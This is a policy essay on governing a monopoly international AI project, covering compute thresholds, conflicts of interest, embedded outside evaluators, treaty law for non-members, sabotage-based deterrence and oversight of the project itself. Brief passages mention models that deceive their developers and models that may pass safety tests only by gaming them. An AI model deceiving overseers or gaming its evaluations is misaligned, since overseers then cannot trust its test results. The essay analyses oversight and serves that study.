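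Suppose a company trains models with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴, and governments begin to prefer them to MAGIC's own. MAGIC could accuse the company of exceeding the limit, but it would need evidence. It could demand stronger proof of safety, or decertify the regulator that approved the company. Or it could lower the limit to 5 × 10²³, which would make it illegal for the company to train another model with the same amount of compute. To do that, MAGIC would only need to know how much compute the company's models had used.

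Whoever sets the compute threshold largely decides who is guilty before any inspector or judge gets involved. Better methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous, so MAGIC could have an honest reason to lower the threshold. It could also give that reason when it was acting in its own interest, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. The main check in Miotti's paper is a meeting, at least once a year, where signatories would discuss changes to the threshold. Miotti doesn't specify whether they could overrule MAGIC.

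Miotti's paper criticises AI companies' voluntary safety policies partly because each company decides how much risk to accept and "which competitors should be deemed sufficiently irresponsible". MAGIC would make the same judgements with the force of law. Government oversight would be a real difference, but the governments would also gain from MAGIC's monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing MAGIC's benefits among the signatories that enforce the ban. In Forethought's plan, the countries that vote on breaches are also the project's shareholders.

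Such an interest lowers the standard of proof calculated earlier, *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm of wrongly condemning a party and *b* the harm of wrongly clearing it. If the judge also gains *g* from shutting down the rival, whether or not it is guilty, the standard becomes (*a* − *g*) ÷ (*a* + *b*). When *a* and *b* are equal and *g* is 40 per cent of *a*, the standard falls from 50 to 30 per cent. The judge could then convict far too often even while weighing all the evidence honestly.

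People who join the project may have a non-financial motive for ruling against a rival. Most of them will believe that outside development is dangerous, since that is the reason for the monopoly, and they may feel that closing a rival does some good even if the charge is doubtful.

### The case for letting the builders judge

The American planners of 1946 thought inspectors had to work at the frontier to recognise a dangerous plant built on a new principle. An AI monopoly would strengthen this argument, because the ban would concentrate frontier knowledge inside the project. If the project discovered a training method that needed only a tenth of the usual compute, its engineers would immediately see why a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in Country X might be as dangerous as one of 10²⁷. Separate inspectors would see this only if the project told them about the method, and everyone it told could leak it.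 A single body that did both the building and the inspecting could act the same day without telling outsiders about the method.

Inspectors also need to see more than a finished model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught several recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before its release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

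This is a good argument for putting inspectors inside the building, but they don't have to work for the builder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested this arrangement at Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it used internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR did the work unpaid, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

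Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. METR's uncertainty was therefore not simply due to a lack of expertise. On this question, at least, working at the frontier had not given Anthropic's researchers a clear answer.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After earlier reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. Outsiders can evidently understand frontier work well enough to challenge the people doing it.

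A monopoly's inspectors would have a harder job than these examples involved. Anthropic invited METR in and explained its work, whereas Country X would not. METR could also compare Anthropic with its competitors. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Under a monopoly, inspectors would have no lawful competitors at the frontier to compare with.

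Access also depends on what the developer will accept. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside groups in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. A treaty would have to give inspectors access as a right, so that the project couldn't narrow it when they found something awkward.

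### The case for separating the jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it, and an AI Safety Project would do technical safety research.

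This puts the builder and the monitor in different institutions. Ho and colleagues group tasks that fit well together and that existing organisations already combine, but they don't defend the division as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. They allow for some mergers, for example between the Commission and the Safety Project, and don't claim that their grouping is the most promising. Their Collaborative has no monopoly, so they don't need to ask whether it could judge a rival fairly.

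Some of their points favour giving several jobs to one body. They note that safety research may work best close to AI development, and that international standard-setting tends to be slow. But they also want a "clear buffer" between the Commission's experts and policymakers with political and economic interests. The same reasoning would support a buffer between those who assess a rival's AI and those who would benefit from shutting it down.

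The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a national agency unrelated to the UN commission of 1946, is the best direct test of mixed roles. A 1954 law required it both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, critics in the 1960s accused the AEC of weak rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

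The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) roles in developing and regulating nuclear power. It also described the AEC's regulators as "weak and undernourished". They had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff and one laboratory worth less than $5 million, while all the agency's technical facilities together were worth $9.7 billion. Regulation's share of the combined budget for regulating and developing civilian reactors rose from 3.8 per cent in 1969 to 14 per cent in 1974, but the number of plants built, planned or on order more than doubled over the same period. The commissioners spent much of their time on new technology and left daily regulation to a subordinate.

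These figures weaken the claim that a separate inspectorate would be short of staff and money. The AEC's regulators were short of both while they shared an agency with the developers, because the two groups had to compete for its budget and its leaders' attention.

President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and two new agencies took over in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated civilian nuclear power, and the Energy Research and Development Administration developed energy technology. Fear of bias was only one motive for the change. The country was in an energy crisis, and the Senate committee also wanted to bring scattered energy research together in one agency.

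The AEC also differs from an AI project in that it promoted the companies it regulated, so its critics thought it too lenient. An AI project would compete with the developers it judged, so it would be more likely to treat them too harshly. The AEC's break-up is still good evidence that a second mission can distort a regulator's work.

### What the remedies would cost

**A separate inspectorate.** The Senate committee dealt sensibly with the expertise problem by guaranteeing the new regulator access to the developer's information and facilities and insisting that it have its own research staff. The committee expected the whole reorganisation to add about $4 million a year to costs, which was small next to the new regulator's planned budget of $125.4 million. An AI treaty could copy both the access and the staffing guarantees, and set the inspectorate's budget as a share of the project's so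 that the two grow together.

The larger drawbacks would be lost expertise and weaker secrecy. Every good engineer who became an inspector would be unavailable for the project's own safety work, and more people would know the secrets that the monopoly exists to protect. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to keep outside safety researchers close to developers, but an inspector who also worked for the project would bring back the original conflict of interest. Cooling-off periods between the two jobs would be better, although they would shrink the pool of recruits.

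Legal separation can also erode. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that President Trump fired an NRC commissioner in 2025 and required White House review of the agency's draft rules. Camacho also reports that officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, gained influence over the NRC. Three serving officials said the agency now made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* responds that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government. Even so, an AI inspectorate would need protection from its largest funder. The treaty could give inspectors fixed terms and bar any single government from dismissing them or withholding their pay.

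**Judges from outside the project.** A country with no stake in the outcome would be hard to find. In Forethought's plan, even non-members in good standing share in the profits. A treaty could instead appoint individuals, such as retired judges and academic engineers, and bar them from working for the project or its contractors. They would need time to learn the technology and clearance to see secret evidence. The project's engineers could testify as expert witnesses about why a run looked dangerous, and X's engineers could challenge them, but the appointees would make the decision.

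**Excluding interested members** takes little time when one member has an unusual interest, such as a large AI company that would gain from the accused company's closure. It doesn't work against an interest that all the members share. If Forethought's plan excluded all nine founders because they owned the project, the holders of the remaining 33 per cent of the equity would also profit from the monopoly. If the excluded members include the countries that control the chip supply, the finding may also be difficult to enforce.

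Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A monopoly project would have an even stronger reason to redact the published reasons for its judgments. If judges explained that a rival's training run was dangerous because of a new training method, they would be telling everyone else that the method worked.

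A useful compromise in METR's agreement let it share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted material. Judges in an AI monopoly could be required to make the same disclosure, and someone other than the project should decide what to redact. Outsiders still couldn't check the redacted material, but they would know how much of a finding depended on it. Arguments over redactions would delay publication, so judges would have to issue an urgent order to pause a run before publishing their reasons.

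**Having another body set the threshold** is probably the most important remedy, because a fair trial is little help to a company if its accuser can change the rule. CIGI's design already has a scientific commission assess risk and a political council decide the final tiers. Using an outside body would add delay, and that body would still depend on the project to tell it about secret advances in training methods.

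A treaty could avoid some of the delay by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, for instance by a factor of three each year, in line with the estimated progress in training methods. The company with models of 8 × 10²³ FLOP would be over MAGIC's limit within three months, but it would have known the date in advance, and MAGIC could not have chosen that date to hurt it. Because a schedule can't anticipate a sudden breakthrough, the treaty could also let MAGIC lower the limit immediately, with the change lapsing after 60 days unless the outside body confirmed it. MAGIC could still abuse this power, but an unjustified cut would delay a rival by about two months instead of closing it for good.

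## What could a finding do to a state that never joined, and would it come in time?

If the judges find that Country X trained above the limit, X can still reply that the limit was never binding on it. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, X would have to accept an obligation expressly and in writing, so the members couldn't treat its silence as agreement. Making the project itself a party to the treaty wouldn't help, because the later convention on treaties with international organisations has a very similar rule on outsiders, according to the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025).

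X never signed the treaty, so it doesn't have even the limited duty of a state that signs without ratifying. Under Article 18, such a state must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it won't join. X could even finish its run and join the following week, because under Article 28 a treaty doesn't normally cover acts completed before a state joined. The treaty could still restrict what X did with the model afterwards.

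### Reaching an outsider

Nearly every country has already agreed, as a UN member, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council could tell X to stop or tell every state to ban large training runs. It made a similarly general rule in 2004, when it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Such decisions need nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them, so X has little to fear if it is a permanent member or has a close ally that is.

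The UN Security Council can act quickly when its five permanent members agree. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 9 October 2006 it tested a bomb. Five days later the Council unanimously demanded an end to the tests and imposed sanctions. North Korea then had a clear legal duty to stop testing, but it tested another bomb in 2009.

Customary law, the rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it, could also bind X. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognises that a treaty rule can become customary law, but this usually takes years. In 1969 the ICJ accepted that a custom could form quickly, but only if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform. That practice had to include the states most affected, which for AI would be the countries with the most chips.

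A monopoly is a poor basis for a rule of customary international law. Its members would go on training large models together while telling everyone else to stop. Many other countries would hold back because they couldn't afford a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so their restraint wouldn't show that they think the law forbids one. X could also object openly and persistently while the rule was forming, which would generally exempt it from the rule.

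Conditional benefits don't require X to accept any obligation. Article 36 lets a treaty give rights to outsiders, presumes that they agree, and requires them to meet the treaty's conditions when they use those rights. Good standing in Forethought's plan works similarly. X receives the benefits while it meets the conditions, and the members can vote to withdraw the benefits without ruling that X has broken a treaty.

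X might argue that some of the benefits are permanent. Under Article 37, the members need an outsider's consent to revoke its right if they originally intended to require that consent. X could say they intended this for the promise not to use AI against its sovereignty, since a security promise is worth much less if the members can cancel it. The argument would probably fail, because Forethought's draft explicitly denies the benefits to countries that are not in good standing. Even without the promise, attacking X would still be unlawful under the UN Charter.

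### How much X would lose

Forethought intends the loss of good standing to work as an enforcement mechanism, which requires the benefits to be worth keeping. The profit share probably isn't worth much to X. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the profits, with half split equally and half by population. Suppose 180 countries with 7 billion people qualify, and X has 50 million people. X would get about 0.06 per cent of the profits, or about $635 million a year if the project made $1 trillion in annual profit. At the 2025 price cited earlier, X's 400,000 chips cost about $12.5 billion, which is nearly 20 years of that income.

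The ban on AI-related trade is a heavier penalty. Forethought's author hopes to persuade some non-members not to supply countries that have lost their good standing. The draft doesn't define "AI-related", which could cover most of what X buys and sells if AI came to do much of the world's work.

A ban that broad might conflict with the members' other treaties. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two states share one treaty and only one of them has joined another, the shared treaty governs their dealings. If X and the members all belong to the World Trade Organization, WTO rules would still apply between them, and the members would have to defend the ban under the WTO's exception for essential security interests.

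Forethought's draft gives only members the right to buy frontier chips, so the finding would not take that right away from X. X would have to get its chips some other way even if it kept every rule.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose restricting access to chips as the main penalty. MAGIC's export controls would apply to every state that had not joined, regardless of what it had trained, so a later finding of a breach could not add to the penalty. The controls would give such a state a reason to join, but no reason to limit its training while it stays outside. A finding would matter more to a signatory, which could lose its supply of chips and perhaps its share of MAGIC's benefits.

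### From first signal to finding

Trade penalties take time to hurt, and would leave X free to use the chips it already has. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke uses these figures to recommend that countries give four months' notice before leaving a treaty. That advice is based on a similar scenario, in which a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build.

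If X built its data centre in four months and trained for 100 days, it would have a finished model about 220 days after breaking ground. Intelsat's members allowed six months just to consult about a rival satellite system. A faster procedure might look like this:

- analysts take 14 days to confirm the first signal;
- X has 10 days to explain;
- inspectors have 7 days to visit, or to report that X refused;
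- experts study the evidence for 21 days;
- both sides have 14 days to argue their case;
- the judges decide within 7 days.

These periods are only illustrative, and some would be tight in a disputed case. They add up to 73 days.

| First signal | Training left | Finding after 73 days | Finding after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | All of it, after four months of building | 147 days before the run ends | 40 days before the run ends |
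| Data centre starts training | 100 days | 27 days before the run ends | 80 days after the run ends |
| 90 days into the run | 10 days | 63 days after the run ends | 170 days after the run ends |

The first row is too optimistic. Seventy-three days after construction starts, X has only a half-finished building, which breaks no compute limit. Under a plain limit, X is in breach once its running total of compute passes the threshold. That would happen on the last of the 100 days with about 290,000 chips, or around day 72 with X's 400,000.

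A treaty can solve this by covering attempts as well as completed runs. Forethought's draft does so for non-members by including the word "tried", though someone would have to prove, before the run was finished, what X was planning. A rule against undeclared chip clusters, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would be easier to apply early. For X, either rule would have to be a condition of receiving benefits.

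Finke also puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. If an American-led project paused for safety work while China continued at its usual pace, China would catch up in roughly seven months. A six-month procedure would use up most of that lead, and a 73-day procedure would use up about a third. The project's lead might be longer than today's, because Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than there would otherwise be.

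How useful a late finding is depends on what one run can achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would take more than a decade, which suggests that members could miss one run and still stop the next. But if X's run produced a system that could automate AI research, a finding 63 days later might be useless.

### Stopping the run before the verdict

An interim order would require X to pause while the case continued. In its 2001 final judgment on the LaGrand execution, the ICJ held that its interim orders are legally binding. X hasn't accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, but the members could make obeying such an order a condition of good standing. For instance, they could suspend X's benefits until the final decision if it didn't pause within 48 hours. None of the monopoly proposals provides for this. The closest is the emergency team in Miotti's *Taking control*, which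 could stop a training run inside a participating country.

A pause would delay X, but X would keep its model, because developers save copies during training and can restart from the latest one. If X's $12.5 billion of chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $8.6 million of their value, and a 14-day pause wastes about $120 million. Staff, power contracts and lost customers would add to that loss.

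The members would be acting on early evidence, so they would often be wrong. In the earlier example of 500 large data centres, about six in ten pauses ordered after two independent warning signals would affect innocent sites. If the two signals' false alarms overlapped, the share would be nearly nine in ten.

Some of those innocent sites would be running AI services, perhaps for hospitals or banks, and a sudden stop could do serious harm. A better order would give X a choice between switching off and admitting inspectors, so that an honest operator could keep serving its customers. This works only if inspectors can tell training from ordinary use, which still needs research. The treaty could also provide for compensation if X was cleared. A bill of $120 million would be small for an AGI project, but it might discourage members from asking for a pause just to slow a competitor.

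If a finding turns out to be wrong, members can lift a pause but can't undo a missile strike. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory, an important source of Sudan's medicines, claiming it was linked to nerve gas. The evidence included a soil sample, but the United States never published proof that settled the matter.

### Would a frightened government wait?

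In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect a standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back because they know others would disable a project that threatened them.

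A government would start by spying on the project. It might then sabotage a training run in secret, for example by recruiting an insider or corrupting the data. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary.

None of this requires a finding. A project could expect an attack if any capable rival believed the project posed an unacceptable risk. X might not even be accused, because training runs are unpredictable and a poor result could look like bad luck.

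The joint project could also be a target. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against monopolies, mainly against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they expect China to resist, and they mention an international version only briefly. But China might see little difference between the two if the United States held 52 per cent of the votes in the international project. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and lists attacks on data centres among the threats other countries could make against a purely American project.

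Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make the standoff safer. States would build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and explain in advance how they would escalate. They would also use inspections to avoid attacking ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually do these inspections and report whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI has no comparable line, because general abilities improve gradually and outsiders can't easily see when a model becomes dangerous. Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at fully automated AI research, but MIRI thinks a government might then have too little time to react.

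Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections leave months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. Nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States hasn't specified exactly how bad an attack would provoke a nuclear response. But a rival might not notice that a laboratory had automated its research, whereas everyone would notice a grid failure.

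**Sabotage may only cause delay.** MIRI notes that saved copies would limit the damage, and that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI adds that sabotage slowed AI projects without halting them in the war games its author had seen. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful, partly because a state that has to protect its project has less to spend on research. Delay could also give a treaty body time to act. In the last row of the table, nine weeks of disruption would let the 73-day procedure finish on the day the run ended.

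Hendrycks and colleagues say that threatening sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten activity it can't see without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with their own spying and sabotage and develop joint verification later. That is plausible for the United States and China, but most countries couldn't check the evidence behind an attack. MIRI suggests setting limits at an earlier stage, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor.

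Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. Their answer is fair if the alternative is a race without rules, but less persuasive if a treaty offers inspectors and a quick hearing, because a government that attacked first would be choosing to bypass them.

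*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, making the standoff dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortifying data centres is impractical for now. They estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

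Other strategists would make AI projects harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, hope that a more resilient AI industry would deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would protect lawful projects from a panicky rival. But if X had the same resilience, members would rely more on trade penalties and a timely finding.

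There is also a legal objection to striking first, though Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and they expect international norms to move toward that view. Norms have been stricter in the past. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, although Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. A government afraid of X might conclude that it could strike first and put up with the criticism.

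### An off-switch for a minority

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, combines a central institution with threats like those in MAIM. An international body would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few sites. It would punish violators by cutting off their access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher steps would require more votes.

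Member states would also have remote off-switches, and perhaps 30 per cent of members acting together could shut a project down without a finding that anyone had broken a rule. In extreme cases, a state with the means could attack a data centre on its own. Under Forethought's draft, by contrast, a little over a third of the votes can block action against X.

A hostile minority could abuse this power to stop a lawful project. The members could raise the threshold, even above 50 per cent, but then a violator's allies could more easily protect it. The central body might also become too powerful. To guard against this, the strategy would have states keep off-switches and weapons outside that body's control, though only some states have weapons that could stop it.

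The strategy would work best on countries that depend on the shared sites. X owns its chips, so the body could cut off its computing power only if those chips had the off-switches. If they didn't, the members might be left with sabotage or missiles.

A missile strike could start a nuclear war if X or an ally had nuclear weapons. The case for accepting this risk is that a strike would come only after milder measures had failed, and that Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But the strategy assumes that falling far behind in AI can threaten a country's survival. If X believed that too, it might see an attack on its data centre as a threat to its existence, which is when a nuclear response is most likely.

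## Could the project itself be found in breach?

Country X could answer any accusation by accusing the project in return. X might argue that if the members ignore their own safety rules, the ban on everyone else only protects a monopoly. Testing that charge would require a rule that binds the project, and someone outside the project's management with the authority to apply it.

### The project's own promises

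Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to stop building and wait for breakthroughs if it can't prove its first models safe. This condition is very strict, but their paper doesn't name anyone to judge the proof. It mentions a monitoring agency to check that the best safety techniques are in use, and suggests that an auditing body like the IAEA could complement MAGIC. It doesn't say that either would have the power to declare that MAGIC should have stopped.

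An auditor with that power would still have to decide what counts as proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no agreed way to test whether a more capable AI system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on such tests only because its training taught it to game them. If "proven" is read strictly, MAGIC would break its promise as soon as it went beyond its first models, but a loose reading would let it keep the promise by passing tests it chose itself. The treaty would have to specify the tests and who runs them.

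CIGI's top risk tier is closed to everyone, including the joint laboratory, but the obligation that Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest falls on states, which must not allow such systems anywhere under their effective control. Suppose the laboratory is in Switzerland and trains a top-tier system. Switzerland would be in breach only if it effectively controlled the laboratory, which belongs to many countries and which Swiss police might have no right to enter. The suggested obligation also exempts systems that "the international community" authorises, so the laboratory could argue that the council had given it permission. CIGI's adjudicator hears disputes between member states, so the other members' most obvious route would be a case against Switzerland.

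Under Forethought's draft, AI development must follow a "responsible scaling policy". AI companies already have such policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards or a pause once their models reach certain levels of ability. Members would adopt the policy by a supermajority vote. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so finding that the project had broken the policy would presumably require two-thirds of the votes.

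When all the equity carries votes, the United States can use its 52 per cent to block any finding against the project, and the other members can use their combined 48 per cent to block any loosening of the policy. Japan, Germany and the rest could therefore keep a strict policy in force but be unable to have the project found in breach of it. If members with two-thirds of the votes wanted the project to carry on, they could avoid a breach by changing the policy before the project broke it.

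The founders would have more physical than legal control. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches, and if the encryption scheme proves feasible, nobody could decrypt the model's weights unless six of the nine agreed. Any four founders could then keep a model locked because they thought it unsafe, without having to show that the project had broken a rule. The author intends both devices as protection against an American takeover, but they would also protect against reckless management. They would be less useful once the project had decrypted a model and begun to run it.

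### Why a court might refuse the case

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, under their founding treaties or agreements with their host countries. Without immunity, a country that housed the project's data centres could use its own courts to control the project, and under Forethought's plan half the data centres would be in the United States. Neither Forethought nor Hausenloy and colleagues mention immunity, but I expect governments would add it.

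Immunity can leave victims with no court or tribunal to hear their claims. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. When victims sued in New York, the court upheld the UN's immunity, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. The UN Secretary-General apologised that year for not having done enough, but the apology was not a legal finding against the UN.

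Some organisations have less protection from lawsuits. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, which Indian villagers had sued over a coal-fired power plant, had only the same immunity as a foreign government. Foreign governments can be sued over commercial activity in the United States. The villagers still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India. An AI project that sold access to its models from American data centres would be more exposed, unless its founding treaty gave it full immunity, which the Supreme Court said such a treaty could do.

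A treaty can also keep immunity but make an exception for safety. ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, has the usual immunities, but its founding agreement requires it to observe French law on nuclear safety and licensing. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER pass a scheduled checkpoint in assembling its reactor, partly because of doubts about radiation shielding, and ITER had to revise its plans. This is the best precedent I know of for an outside body stopping an international project before an accident. But if an AI project copied this arrangement, its host country would gain a power over the project that other members lacked. The other founding countries in Forethought's proposal might accept an American regulator for the American half of the project only if their own regulators had the same power over the rest.

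Under Article 34 of the ICJ's Statute, only states may be parties to cases before it, so X could not sue the project there even if both agreed. X could try suing the project's members instead. Yugoslavia tried this in 1999, suing ten NATO countries over the bombing of its territory. The Court dismissed all ten cases for lack of jurisdiction, the last eight in 2004.

### Responsibility without a judge

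An organisation can break international law even if no court can hear the case. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations. Under the Articles, an organisation is responsible when its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach and make full reparation for the injury it caused.

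The Articles are not a treaty, and many of them rest on little practice. Only those to whom the project owes an obligation can rely on them. Article 10 covers obligations that an organisation may owe its members under its own rules, so Canada could perhaps complain that Forethought's project had ignored its scaling policy. X, as an outsider, probably couldn't. X would have a better claim under the promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, provided X was still in good standing. In either case, the complaint would go to the project itself, which could reject it.

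The ICJ's rule on parties doesn't apply to its advisory opinions, which answer a legal question without deciding a case between two sides. The UN General Assembly and Security Council can ask for one, as can other UN bodies and agencies that the General Assembly has authorised. Forethought's project would be outside the UN system, so it would have no right to ask. But X could lobby the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Mauritius, which couldn't sue Britain over the Chagos Islands without Britain's consent, did this in 2017. Two years later the Court advised that Britain's administration of the islands was unlawful.

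In one case the Court found that an international organisation had broken its own founding treaty. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, had a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 countries. Under the founding convention, at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia had the third-largest registered fleet in the world and Panama the eighth, though foreigners owned most of the ships. In January 1959 the organisation's Assembly left both countries off the committee. They objected, and the Assembly asked the Court whether it had followed the convention in setting up the committee.

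In June 1960 the Court answered, by nine votes to five, that it had not. The phrase referred to registered tonnage, and the Assembly's power to elect the committee didn't allow it to pass over countries that qualified. The opinion wasn't binding, but the Assembly accepted it. In April 1961 it dissolved the committee, set up a new one that included Liberia and Panama, and confirmed the measures the old one had taken.

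The case is encouraging because the organisation asked for the ruling and then obeyed it. But the judges had an easy factual question, since anyone could look up how much shipping each country had registered. Nobody can check whether a model is "proven safe" that way. The process also took about 27 months from the disputed election to the new committee, long enough for eight training runs of 100 days each. And an AI project's members would be tempted to copy the Assembly's last step, by admitting that they had trained a model in breach of the rules and then voting to keep it.

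A treaty could improve on this by letting a minority of members, say a quarter, request an opinion and by making that opinion binding. The UN's convention on its own immunities already has a similar rule. If the UN and a member disagree about the convention, they must accept the Court's advisory opinion as decisive.

### A panel that hears outsiders

People outside the World Bank can complain to its Inspection Panel that the Bank has violated its own policies. The Bank's board created the Panel in 1993, after an independent review severely criticised the Bank's handling of a dam project in India. Two or more people can complain if they believe the violation has harmed them or is likely to. The Panel has three members, who may not have worked for the Bank in the previous two years and may never work for it afterwards.

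The Panel first checks whether a complaint qualifies and hears management's side. It then recommends whether to investigate, and the board decides. If there is an investigation, the Panel reports whether the Bank broke its policies, management proposes a remedy, and the board decides whether to approve it. The Panel can't award compensation or stop a project.

The Panel's findings can still matter. In 1999, after a Tibetan advocacy group complained, the World Bank's board ordered the Panel to investigate a plan to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers in western China. The Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies. In July 2000 the board rejected management's proposal for going ahead. China then withdrew its request for the money and said it would carry out the plan itself, so the finding held the Bank to its rules without stopping the resettlement.

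A similar panel for an AI project would need different rules on who may complain. Villagers can see a dam and show that it will flood their fields, but nobody outside a sealed laboratory can see a dangerous training run, and a loss of control would threaten everyone rather than a particular group. The treaty could allow complaints from the project's staff, any member government and any country in good standing, and let the panel open cases itself. The treaty should also prevent the board from blocking an investigation, because the board might have approved the conduct in question.

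### Outsiders inside AI companies

Such a panel would depend on people who could see the project's work, and AI companies began testing such access in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would show evaluators the private evidence and have them publish their conclusions and reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use the company's equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

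| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic grants it | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |

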